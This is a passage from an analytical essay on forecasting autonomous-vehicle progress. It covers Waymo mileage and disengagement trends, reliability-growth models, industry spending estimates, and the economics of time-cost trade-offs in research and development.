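The method can also be applied to miles driven. In *Autonomous vehicle timeline*, Stewart estimated that Waymo's cars covered 27 million miles in 2024 and assumed that this was a quarter of all self-driving in the US, which would make about one American mile in 30,000 autonomous. If mileage tripled every year, as Stewart says Waymo's roughly did between 2014 and 2019, nearly all driving would be autonomous by about 2034. At 75 per cent growth a year, Waymo's average for 2014 to 2024, it would take until about 2044. The ten-year difference comes entirely from which years of Waymo's growth are extended. Tripling also overstates the earlier growth, since going from 100,000 miles to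 8 million in five years is a factor of 2.4 a year, which would move the 2034 date to about 2036. So far Waymo has stayed close to the faster projection, with about 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026. But this method forecasts how many cars companies will run and doesn't take into account whether the cars are improving.

Assuming a constant doubling time most often misleads when test conditions change. Suppose a company's cars manage 20,000 miles per disengagement in a quiet suburb and 4,000 in a city centre. If the company moves half its driving from the suburb to the centre, its average drops from 20,000 to about 6,700 with no change in the software. Even if engineers then doubled reliability in both places, the average would be about 13,300, and the annual report would still show a decline. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that California's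 reports don't record the type of road, so outsiders can't correct for this. The distortion is likely to be worst for successful companies, because they move on to harder streets once they can handle the easy ones.

### Reliability as a power of miles driven

Another approach ties progress to experience instead of the calendar. Cars meet a problem, engineers fix it, and the cars drive on until they meet the next one. The common problems turn up first, so each further improvement takes more driving than the last. Engineers often describe this with a power law,

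miles between failures = *c* × *M*^*α*,

where *M* is the total distance driven, *c* is a constant and *α* measures how much the developers learn from each mile. With *α* = 0.5, doubling the total distance makes the cars about 41 per cent more reliable. A fifty-fold improvement takes 50² = 2,500 times the miles.

The miles required depend heavily on the exponent. At *α* = 0.7 the same improvement takes about 270 times the miles, and at 0.3 it takes 460,000 times. Waymo's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 and more than 20 million by 2020, roughly a fifteenfold increase, while miles per disengagement rose tenfold. These public figures give a crude estimate of about 0.86 for the exponent, at which the improvement would take about 95 times the miles. The estimate rests on two points and includes the jump of 2016, so it is probably too optimistic to extend very far.

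A power law and a constant doubling time can describe the same history. If a fleet's total mileage doubles every eight months and the exponent *α* is 0.5, reliability doubles every sixteen months. The two forecasts differ once the mileage starts growing at a different rate. The 2,500-fold increase in mileage takes about seven years if the total triples every year, and fourteen if it grows by 75 per cent a year.

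*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* fits eight models of this family, including a power law known as the Duane model, to reports of 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, the models predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one, and the predictions were compared with the actual distances. Most models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The best calibrated was the Musa-Okumoto model, in which failures accumulate with the logarithm of distance driven. After each model was corrected for its past errors, most roughly agreed on a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. This is consistent with Waymo's reported average of 11,017 miles, because the median gap between random events is about 0.69 times the mean. The models can therefore measure present performance well and predict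 the next disengagement tolerably, but this does not show that they can predict how well the cars will perform in ten years.

Long-range forecasts depend on the choice of formula, because curves that lie close together over two years of data can diverge widely when extended. Hong and colleagues fitted three standard formulas to data from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, along with a flexible curve that can reveal a poor fit. Under the Musa-Okumoto formula, the failure rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. Under the Gompertz and Weibull formulas, the total number of failures approaches a ceiling, as if the software would eventually run out of faults.

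There is no obvious limit to how much self-driving software can improve, because new situations keep arising. If there are a thousand kinds of rare event, and each causes a car to fail once in 100 million miles, together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles. Fixing one kind completely improves reliability by only about 0.1 per cent, and a fleet that drives a million miles a year will still encounter about ten of these events annually. One such event occurred in San Antonio in April 2026, when Waymo had already driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and was swept into a creek. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 robotaxis, Ride AI reported. A trend fitted to earlier crashes would not have predicted a failure caused by floodwater.

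Road miles may also be the wrong unit. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, about 500 times as many as it had driven. If developers learn a good deal from simulation, a power law based on road miles will include progress that didn't come from driving on roads, and its exponent won't apply to a company that tests differently.

### Equal work for each nine

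In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, called progress a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has two. Each added nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures and, by Karpathy's rule of thumb, takes about the same amount of work.

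Demonstrations fool people because a short ride without a failure is weak evidence of reliability. Karpathy recalled a perfect ride in one of Waymo's cars around 2014, after which he thought the technology was very close. By the arithmetic behind RAND's calculation, thirty miles without a failure gives 95 per cent confidence only that the car fails less than once every ten miles. The ride could therefore have demonstrated only one nine of reliability, meaning 90 per cent of miles without a failure. Waymo's cars had about four nines in 2018 if every disengagement counts as a failure. Human drivers have about 5.7 nines for reported crashes and eight for deaths.

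Turning the rule into a date requires knowing how long each nine takes. Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. A fifty-fold improvement is 1.7 nines, so at that pace it would take about three to four years, much less than the 7.5 years implied by a 16-month doubling time. But he was unsure of the count, and counting two nines instead of three lengthens the estimate by half. It's also unclear what the percentages refer to, and handling 90 per cent of drives is very different from handling 90 per cent of miles.

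Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work contradicts the power law if "work" means miles, because with an exponent of 0.5 each nine takes a hundred times as many miles as all the driving before it. The two can both be right if "work" means engineers' time, since a fleet that grows a hundredfold might show a team of the same size the problems it must fix to reach the next nine. For a company with constant staff, the rule then amounts to a constant doubling time. A company that is hiring should reach each nine sooner, though how much sooner depends on what the extra spending buys. The rule also assumes that the next nine involves the same kind of problem as the last, which is doubtful if the remaining failures need better sensors or a different design.

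### A new technical approach

All of these methods extrapolate from the record of one way of building the software. Developers have been replacing hand-written rules with large learned models, which may improve at a different rate. In a 2025 study, Waymo researchers trained models of many sizes on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how other road users would move and to plan the car's own path. Performance improved as a power law of the computing used in training, much as it does for language models, and the larger models also drove better in simulation.

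The study is useful evidence that more computing still helps, and it gives forecasters a trend to extend that doesn't depend on rare crashes. But it measures prediction error and simulated driving, and we don't know how much a given fall in prediction error would reduce injuries, so it doesn't show how quickly roads will become safer. Because most driving is routine, a model can improve its average score by getting better at predicting ordinary traffic while still handling a flooded road as badly as before.

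A change of approach can also make the cars worse. Zhao and colleagues warn that a trend in past failures can't assure anyone that the latest update is safe, since an update can raise the failure rate and the prediction won't change until something goes wrong. The rarer the failure, the more driving it takes to check an update. Waymo was driving about 560,000 miles a day in the spring of 2026. By the three-divided-by-the-rate rule, after a major update it would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or about 25 days, to confirm that its cars still crashed seriously less often than human drivers. The previous version had one serious crash every 90 million miles, so confirming that the new one was no worse would take 270 million miles without a serious crash, or about sixteen months. Waymo would almost certainly have changed the software again by then.

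## Counting what has been spent

Forecasters can use spending as well as progress. Ideally they would know how much developers spent each year on making the cars drive better. Hardly any company publishes that, so forecasters assemble yearly figures from court papers, press estimates, funding announcements and consultants' databases. Available totals range from $1.1 billion to $231 billion, mostly because they count different things.

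### Google and Waymo

The oldest solid figure is that Google spent $1.1 billion on self-driving cars from the project's start in 2009 to the end of 2015, or about $157 million a year. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* recounts how the figure became public by accident. In 2017 Waymo was suing Uber over trade secrets, and a Waymo financial analyst testified about what the technology had cost to develop. Every dollar amount in the transcript was blacked out except this one, which appeared in a question from Uber's lawyer. Waymo wanted damages based on development costs, so it had a reason to count generously, and it gave the same $1.1 billion as the cost of three separate trade secrets. The figure is still useful for forecasting because it covers the whole programme between known dates.

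Since 2020, the public financial figures for Waymo have mostly been funding rounds. Waymo announced a $2.25 billion round in March 2020 and had expanded it to $3.2 billion by July. It raised another $2.5 billion in June 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s Waymo raises massive $2.5B round to develop autonomous vehicles* (2021), and $5.6 billion in October 2024. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports that the February 2026 round raised $16 billion and valued the company at $126 billion. The four rounds total $27.3 billion.

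Alphabet took part in all of these rounds, though people often call them outside rounds. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet would supply $13 billion of the latest $16 billion, leaving $3 billion for everybody else. In October 2026 Waymo also borrowed for the first time. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) reported that it took a $5 billion loan at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate. That margin alone costs over $260 million a year, more than Google spent on the project in an average year before 2016.

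The $126 billion is the value investors put on Waymo, not money spent. That valuation was $45 billion in October 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise*. In early December 2026, Waymo was discussing a sale of about $500 million of employees' shares at a valuation of $140 billion (Eastmoney, *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元*, 2026). The employees would keep that money, so none of it belongs in a series on development spending.

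### Where the $16 billion and the $100 billion come from

In early February 2020 the technology news site The Information added up what 30 companies had spent on developing fully self-driving cars and got at least $16 billion. Waymo, Cruise and Uber accounted for half of it, and Apple, Baidu, Ford and Toyota for most of the rest. *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars*, which summarises the estimate, puts Waymo's share at $3.5 billion. Most of the money seems to have gone on engineers' salaries and road testing. Equipping a test car cost $250,000 to $500,000, so equipping even Waymo's fleet of up to 600 cost at most $300 million.

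This industry total comes closest to what a forecaster wants, because it counts spending instead of fundraising and focuses on full self-driving. It leaves out Tesla, apparently because few people then saw Tesla as a contender.

By late 2022, the usual figure for what had been spent on self-driving cars was $100 billion. When Ford closed its self-driving venture Argo AI that October, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the industry had invested more than that in Level 4 driving, according to CUNY's *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals* (2022). The figure most likely comes from an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, which *McKinsey reveals the $bns spent on mobility* (Spencer, 2021) covered in May 2021.

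McKinsey's *Mobility's future* counts nearly $330 billion invested since 2010 in more than 2,000 companies working on automation, connectivity, electric vehicles and "smart mobility", which is mostly ride-hailing. It puts automation and smart mobility together at $206 billion. A chart in MHP's *Close the Autonomous Gap*, which appears to use the same data, splits this into $106 billion and $100 billion. The smaller figure must be smart mobility, because McKinsey describes the $83 billion that went to ride-hailing as over 80 per cent of that category.

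Most of that $106 billion had little to do with robotaxis. Chip companies received $51 billion and makers of driver-assistance parts $36 billion, which leaves about $19 billion for everything else. That is close to The Information's $16 billion, but partly by coincidence. McKinsey counts investment in companies, so it would miss most of what Google and Apple spent internally. It also reports carmakers' own development budgets separately, at more than $200 billion since 2014, about 80 per cent of it for electric vehicles. However, its total includes takeovers. Intel agreed to pay $15.3 billion for the driver-assistance company Mobileye in 2017, and that money went to Mobileye's shareholders. The $100 billion is therefore far too high as a measure of Level 4 development, even though it leaves out some of the largest Level 4 budgets.

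The totals also depend on when McKinsey compiled them and how many companies it knew about. All of its editions start in 2010. *111 Mrd. US-Dollar seit 2010*, from 2017, found $111 billion for all kinds of mobility in about 1,000 companies, and *Start me up*, from 2019, found $220 billion in 1,100. Some of the later rise to $330 billion may come from the 900 or so companies that McKinsey added. The 2021 article puts investment since the start of 2019 at over $80 billion on McKinsey's site but over $100 billion in the Automotive World version. Both versions give about $51 billion for 2019 and $39 billion for 2020 up to October, which makes $90 billion, so the higher figure probably includes a projection for the rest of the year.

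McKinsey's latest total for automation, from *The road ahead for mobility investment* (July 2025), is $231 billion in 612 companies. *Looking under the hood*, the article behind that total, mentions $31.5 billion in deals for ARM, whose chip designs run most of the world's smartphones. It also counts ARM's $5 billion stock market flotation, although the proceeds went to ARM's owner, SoftBank.

That count stops at the end of 2024, so forecasters have to add figures for 2025 and 2026 company by company. Waymo alone raised $21 billion in 2026 through its share issue and its loan, more than The Information estimated all 30 companies together had spent by early 2020.

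### Well-funded projects that closed

Reports of what General Motors put into Cruise differ by a factor of four. *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, says GM invested $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) says more than $10 billion. The company's accounts are a better guide. They show that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, on revenue of less than $500 million. An operating loss is costs minus revenue, so Cruise's costs were somewhat over $10 billion.

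Argo AI raised $3.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022). Ford committed $1 billion of this in 2017 and Volkswagen $2.6 billion in 2020. But $1.6 billion of Volkswagen's contribution was a business unit that it folded into Argo (Naughton and Rauwald, *The self-driving car race heats up*, 2020), so only about $2 billion was cash. Ford then wrote down its stake by $2.7 billion, according to Quartz's *Ford and Volkswagen hit reverse gear on self-driving cars*, but this was an accounting loss and shouldn't be included in a spending series.

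Uber's self-driving unit spent $2.5 billion in five years and was still far from having a car that could drive reliably for any length of time, according to Efrati's *Infighting, 'Busywork,' Missed Warnings*. Uber handed the unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020. Apple cancelled its car in February 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, The New York Times reported, though that sum covered designing a whole electric car as well as its driving software.

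The four projects at Cruise, Apple, Argo and Uber cost roughly $25 billion. Waymo had probably spent between $4 billion and $6 billion when it opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. This range adds several months of spending to The Information's estimate and allows for the possibility that the estimate left out the early years. Cruise and Apple each spent more than that. Cruise sold driverless rides in San Francisco until the 2023 crash, but Argo, Uber and Apple never opened a driverless service to the public.

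Of the seven biggest spenders of early 2020, only Waymo and Baidu now run large driverless services. GM, Uber, Apple and Ford gave up on theirs, and Toyota has nothing comparable of its own. Tesla, which wasn't in the count, runs driverless cars in eight cities. McKinsey's 2017 edition called investment "usually a good predictor" of a technology's future significance. That looks fair for robotaxis as a whole, but budgets were a poor predictor of which companies would succeed.

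Still, the closures are better evidence about how long owners will pay than about whether the technology works. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business, along with growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping. Ford's technology chief, Doug Field, did blame the difficulty, saying that building a robotaxi for a dense city was harder than putting a man on the moon, according to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022). But Farley complained that nobody had found a profitable business model at scale.

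Some of the work also continued after the projects ended. GM moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance, and Ford and Volkswagen absorbed parts of Argo. The $25 billion was therefore not all wasted, though not all of it counts as progress towards the next robotaxi.

### How the scope changes the growth rate

| Period | Amount ($ billion) | Type of figure | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
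| 2009–2015 | 1.1 | Spent | Google's whole programme | IEEE Spectrum |
| To early 2020 | 3.5 | Spent (estimate) | Waymo | *Apple and Its Rivals Have Spent $16 Billion on Self-Driving Cars* |
| To early 2020 | At least 16 | Spent (estimate) | 30 companies, without Tesla | The Information |
| 2010 to about late 2020 | 106 | Invested, including takeovers | Automation, mostly chips and driver assistance | MHP |
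| To October 2022 | Over 100 | Invested | Level 4, according to Farley | CUNY |
| 2010–2024 | 231 | Invested, including takeovers | Automation, 612 companies | McKinsey |
| 2020 | 3.2 | Raised | Waymo | Waymo |
| June 2021 | 2.5 | Raised | Waymo | SiliconANGLE |
| October 2024 | 5.6 | Raised | Waymo | McKinsey |
| February 2026 | 16 | Raised | Waymo | Waymo |
| October 2026 | 5 | Borrowed | Waymo | Dina |
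| About 2015–2020 | 2.5 | Spent | Uber's unit | Efrati |
| 2017–2022 | 3.6 | Raised, 1.6 of it not in cash | Argo AI | SiliconANGLE |
| 2016–2024 | Over 10 | Spent | Cruise | KQED |
| About 2014–2024 | Over 10 | Spent | Apple's whole car | The New York Times |

The best-known figures for cumulative spending are not directly comparable, because Google's $1.1 billion at the end of 2015 covers one company and The Information's $16 billion in early 2020 covers 30. Calculating growth from one to the other gives a misleading 92 per cent a year. For a single company, going from Google's $1.1 billion to Waymo's $3.5 billion, the growth is 33 per cent a year, or about 42 per cent if the $3.5 billion leaves out the years before 2016.

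The choice of growth rate matters a good deal for a forecast. For example, if a milestone required ten times the cumulative spending of early 2020, reaching it would take three and a half years with cumulative spending growing at 92 per cent a year, and eight years at 33 per cent.

Adding the $100 billion makes the problem worse, because cumulative spending would have had to double roughly every year between early 2020 and October 2022. At that rate, it would now exceed $1.5 trillion. McKinsey's data had reached $106 billion by about the end of 2020, less than a year after The Information counted $16 billion, but the $90 billion difference was not spent on robotaxis in those months. Within McKinsey's series, the total for automation grew by about 20 per cent a year from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024.

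### Building a usable series

A forecaster should date money by when a company spends it, which can be years after the company raises it. Waymo raised nothing between October 2024 and February 2026, so a fundraising series would show zero for 2025, when its annual rides more than tripled. Spreading each round over the time until the next one helps a little, and gives about $2.5 billion a year from March 2020, $0.7 billion a year from June 2021 and $4.4 billion a year from October 2024. The dip from June 2021 is probably an artefact, because Alphabet could also pay for Waymo directly. Alphabet's accounts don't show how much it paid, because they have combined Waymo with other ventures under "Other Bets". Adding Alphabet's payments to the funding rounds would also count some dollars twice.

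Whether to count the leading company's spending or the whole industry's depends on how much work the companies duplicate. If 30 companies each teach a car to recognise traffic cones, the industry pays 30 times for one skill. But people and ideas also move between companies, as when a former Google engineer ran Argo. The leader's spending is a sensible lower limit for the useful total, and the industry's is an upper one. In early 2020 those limits were $3.5 billion and $16 billion. If a forecast changes greatly between them, we can't learn much from it about the effect of money.

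Inflation is a smaller problem. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 per cent since 2014, so Google's $1.1 billion is about $1.5 billion in today's dollars. Converting every row to the same year's dollars takes a few minutes and lowers the growth rates by a few percentage points at most.

Separating research spending from spending on fleets and operations is harder, and it matters more every year. To enter a new area, a company has to buy cars, map the area in detail and open a local maintenance hub. Suppose a company's budget rises from $2 billion to $5 billion while the part spent on vehicles and operations rises from $0.5 billion to $3.2 billion. Total spending has grown by 150 per cent, but research has grown only from $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, or 20 per cent. Waymo has earmarked both its $16 billion and its loan mainly for expansion and hasn't published how much will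 go to research. A forecast of when robotaxis will reach fifty cities can count most of that money. A forecast of when the cars will cope with snow or flooded roads should count only the research spending, which outsiders have to guess.

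## How far more spending shortens development

A company that doubles its development budget usually finishes somewhat sooner, but rarely in half the time, and pays more in total. Economists call this relation between speed and total cost the time-cost trade-off. The main studies cover weapons, drugs, factories and oil fields, so a forecaster has to judge how far their findings apply to robotaxis.

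### Three ways to buy time

In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) recalls how he and Merton Peck picked up the idea at Bell Telephone Laboratories and developed it in a 1962 book on weapons. A sponsor can speed up development by adding people, though each addition helps less than the one before. It can also overlap steps, starting the next test before learning everything useful from the last one. Or it can pay for several approaches to the same problem at once, so that at least one succeeds as early as possible.

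All three ways of speeding up development cost extra. A robotaxi company might overlap steps by ordering a thousand cars before its engineers have settled on the sensors, but it then has to pay to refit the cars if the engineers change their minds. A sponsor that funds parallel approaches also pays for the ones that fail.

The atomic bomb project shows why a sponsor might accept that. In 1942 American officials were backing five ways of producing the bomb's fissionable material, which they expected to cost about $100 million each, and they carried four into production. Backing only the favourite would have been risky, because the perceived ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the centrifuge plant eleven months later.

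Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out what parallel approaches cost. Suppose a team can think of *N* approaches, each of which takes one period, costs one unit of money and has a probability *p* of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With ten approaches at 20 per cent each, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

If the team tries all ten at once, it finishes in one period and spends ten units, because it has paid for everything before it learns which approach worked. If it tries them in turn, it can stop at the first success. It needs the second approach with probability 0.8, the third with probability 0.64, and so on, so the average number of approaches it pays for is

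1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / 0.2 ≈ 4.5.

Each approach takes one period and costs one unit, so the average time and the average cost are both 4.5. The same formulas apply to the schedules in between. The last column gives the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is roughly the percentage rise in total cost for each 1 per cent cut in time.

| Approaches tried at once | Average time (periods) | Average cost (units) | Elasticity, compared with the row above |
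|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

The chance of success is 89 per cent in every row. Going from one approach at a time to two saves 44 per cent of the time and adds only 11 per cent to the cost. Going from five to ten saves 25 per cent of the time and adds 51 per cent to the cost. The elasticity therefore depends on how hurried the project already is, and a forecaster who measured it on an unhurried project would overestimate how much time extra money saves on a hurried one.

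Speeding up development also raises costs more when the sponsor wants a higher chance of success. Scherer compared doing all the work in one period with spreading it over 25. Doing it in one period multiplied the average cost by about 4.3 when the plan needed a 99 per cent chance of success, but only by 1.4 when a 50 per cent chance was enough.

The model leaves out learning. A team that tries approaches one at a time can learn from the first failure and choose a better second approach, which it can't do if it starts all ten on the same day. Teams working in parallel can also benefit by sharing ideas, but Scherer thought this effect was probably weaker.

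The assumption that matters most for self-driving is that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all ten rely on one idea, which has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and that each approach has a 40 per cent chance of working if it is. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops from 89 per cent to just under 50. Adding more approaches that rely on the same idea could not raise it above 50. Scherer warned that organisations tend to create this dependence themselves, because their teams tend to follow the line their technical leaders favour.

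### When faster is also cheaper

The economist Richard Nelson published an example in 1961 in which faster development seems to save money. An air force wants a new fighter but doesn't know which design will turn out well. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds several prototypes, it finishes a good one if it has one, and a poor one otherwise.

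With one prototype, development costs an average of 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million and takes an average of 58 months. A second prototype raises the chance of at least one good design from 40 to 64 per cent. It adds $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later development, so the average total cost falls to $88 million and the average time to 50.8 months.

| Plan | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) |
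|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| One prototype | 90 | 58 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 |

The top row shows Scherer's reply to Nelson, who had compared parallel prototypes only with a single one. An air force that builds one prototype and tries another only if the first is poor spends less than under any of Nelson's plans, but waits longer. With that option included, saving time costs money again. The single prototype was a bad plan because it committed the air force to whatever design it got.

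Nelson's point about duplication still holds after the correction. If each month of delay costs the air force $1 million, the best plan is to build three prototypes at once and discard two. An earlier paper, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), recommended parallel projects most clearly where the sponsor wants a large advance, doesn't know which design is best and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Self-driving around 2016 met the first two conditions. It met the third less well, because a company could put a demonstration car on the road for a few million dollars but needed billions to find out whether the design would work without a driver.

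At a meeting in the early 1960s, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest way to develop something was also the cheapest. Scherer thought he had overheads in mind, the rent and salaries that a project incurs every month however little gets done.

Both men can be right about different projects. Suppose a project has overheads of $5 million a month, and the work costs $2,000 million divided by the number of months allowed for it. Over 40 months the total is 200 + 50 = $250 million. Over 20 months it is 100 + 100 = $200 million, so halving the schedule saves money, as Schriever said it would. Over 10 months it is 50 + 200 = $250 million, so the second halving adds back the $50 million that the first one saved. Shortening this project therefore saves money until the schedule reaches 20 months, and after that the sponsor has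 to pay more to finish sooner.

### From a budget to a date

Forecasters usually know something about annual spending, not about the total cost of a project that hasn't ended. To get from one to the other, suppose that total cost *C* rises as the time *T* shrinks, with a constant elasticity *e*:

*C* = *k* × *T*^(−*e*),

where *k* reflects how hard the project is. Annual spending *S* is total cost divided by time, so *S* = *k* × *T*^(−(1+*e*)). Solving for time gives

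*T* = (*k* / *S*)^(1/(1+*e*)).

Development time is therefore inversely proportional to annual spending raised to the power 1/(1 + *e*). If *e* = 1, the power is one half, so quadrupling the annual budget only halves the time. The sponsor pays four times as much a year for half as many years, so the total cost doubles. Here is how larger budgets would affect a project that would otherwise take ten years.

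| Elasticity *e* | Years with twice the budget | Years with 4 times | Years with 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.6 |

People who expect ten times the money to make progress ten times as fast implicitly assume the relationship in the first row. Raising the rate of progress by half, as in the opening example of the imaginary car, takes 2.25 times the money if *e* = 1 and 3.4 times if *e* = 2.

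The table's figures also apply only if the larger budget starts on the first day. Money that arrives later can shorten only the remaining work. If the ten-year project's budget quadruples at the end of year four, then with *e* = 1 the remaining six years shrink to three, and the project takes seven years instead of five.

Sponsors' spending gives some indication of *e*. Scherer's rule is that a sponsor should keep spending to finish sooner until the next bit of time saved costs as much as it is worth. In the formula above, time saved costs *e* × *S* per year. A company that follows the rule, spends $4 billion a year and values a year's head start at $6 billion must therefore be working at a pace where *e* is about 1.5. Companies push further into the expensive part of the curve when finishing early is worth more. This is a reason to expect extra money to shorten development less in a lucrative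 field such as robotaxis than in a neglected one, provided that companies choose their pace sensibly.

### What the measured elasticities mean

Measuring *e* properly would require developing the same thing twice at different speeds. Nobody does that, so researchers have either asked managers what a different schedule would have cost or compared different projects.

In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied trade-off curves for 29 product innovations. They examined why some curves were steeper than others and used managers' estimates to calculate how fast each project should have gone to earn the most profit. This method suits forecasters because it compares the same project at several speeds, but the managers had experienced each project at only one speed and had to estimate the others.

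Such estimates are doubtful. Mansfield (1996), in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, reviewed how well drug companies had predicted the cost and length of their own projects. At one company, projects on average cost 1.78 times the estimate and took 1.61 times as long as estimated. At another, the ratios were 2.11 and 2.95. People who misjudge their actual schedule by this much probably can't say accurately what a faster one would have cost.

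David Teece's 1977 paper *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* studied 20 projects in which companies built factories abroad using American technology. It found that finishing a project sooner raised its cost, and by a larger proportion for large projects, for large firms and for technology that nobody had yet sold. If the same holds for robotaxis, speeding up the first driverless service costs proportionally more than speeding up the fiftieth, so a forecaster should use a higher *e* for a new ability, such as driving in snow, than for opening more cities with software that already works.

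*Time Compression (Dis)Economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), one of the larger studies, estimated how cost varied with development time for 459 oil and gas investments made between 1997 and 2010. About 88 per cent would have been cheaper if the company had gone faster, with an average saving of $6.3 million for each month cut. The other 12 per cent would have cost more. The finding suggests that many companies work more slowly than the cheapest pace, and it weakens any inference that relies on their choosing their speed well. It doesn't necessarily contradict Scherer's model, in which haste is expensive because companies pay for rival approaches. An oil company building a production facility has little need to do that, because it mostly knows what it has to build.

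Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, had by far the largest sample, 4,294 projects that American defence contractors had completed. He measured how much more effort went into projects that lasted longer, and found elasticities of 1.27 for basic research, 1.08 for applied research and 0.91 for development. The last figure means that a development project that was 10 per cent longer took about 9 per cent more work. These elasticities can't go straight into the formula as values of *e*, because they have the opposite sign.

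With the sign corrected, the formula gives nonsense. For development projects, *e* would be −0.91 and the power would be 1/(1 − 0.91), or about 11, so doubling the budget would make a project finish about 2,000 times faster. For basic research, the power is negative, so a larger budget would delay the result.

Lichtenberg's figures compare easy projects with hard ones. Hard projects take longer and cost more, which hides what a sponsor could have gained or lost by hurrying. The projects were also small, typically employing about one professional for 1.4 years. The data measure years of professional work instead of dollars, so they leave out the equipment and computing that make up much of a robotaxi budget.

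Cost and time also rise together when a project turns out harder than its managers expected. Williamson, reviewing work on defence purchasing, cites a correlation of 0.57 between schedule overruns and cost overruns in weapons programmes. Unexpected difficulties add to both, so the correlation doesn't mean that the programmes would have saved money by hurrying. Sponsors may still have some choice about which overruns more. In Mansfield's comparison, aircraft and missile projects cost 3.2 times their estimates but took only 1.4 times as long as planned, while new products at the second drug company cost 2.75 times the estimate and took 3.24 times as long. One plausible explanation is that the military paid to protect its schedules and the drug company didn't.

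Spending can also rise because a project is going well. In Lichtenberg's data, contractors planned to spend about 30 per cent more on a continuing project in the coming year than their annual average so far, though roughly half of that increase reflected overambitious plans. He was testing Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro's theory that a firm should spend more as it nears completion because the payoff is closer and more certain. Waymo raised its largest sum when it already had a working service to expand. Its budget and its progress have risen together partly because progress attracts money.

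### The projects that never finish

Nearly all of these studies cover projects that were completed, but many projects never are. At one drug laboratory that Mansfield studied, about a quarter of 79 projects never met their technical objectives. Managers had put the average chance of success at 81 per cent, close to the actual 76, but they were bad at predicting which projects would fail. Even the best predictions based on their estimates were wrong 30 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent by chance.

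Leaving out failed projects understates the cost of development. If rushed projects fail more often, it also understates the extra cost of finishing sooner. Suppose ten rushed projects cost $2 billion each and take three years, while ten slower ones cost $1.5 billion each and take six. Five of the rushed projects and one of the slower ones fail after spending their full budgets. Among the projects that succeed, halving the time raises the cost by a third, so *e* is about 0.4. Counting the failures, each success costs $4 billion in the rushed group and $1.67 billion in the slower group, so *e* is about 1.3. Quadrupling the annual budget would cut a ten-year development time to 3.7 years with the first value and 5.5 years with the second.

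When Mansfield calculated returns on innovations, he asked each company how much it had spent on projects it never brought to market for every dollar spent on one that it did, and increased his estimate of research costs to match. A forecaster can do something similar for self-driving cars by adding the roughly $25 billion spent at Cruise, Apple, Argo and Uber to the cost of the services that survived. It's harder to correct the development time, because nobody knows when a cancelled project would have finished.

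None of this gives a measured value of *e* for self-driving. A range from 0.5 to 2 seems reasonable, with *e* = 1 as a convenient middle value, but a forecast should show how much its predicted date changes across that range.

### What money can hurry in self-driving

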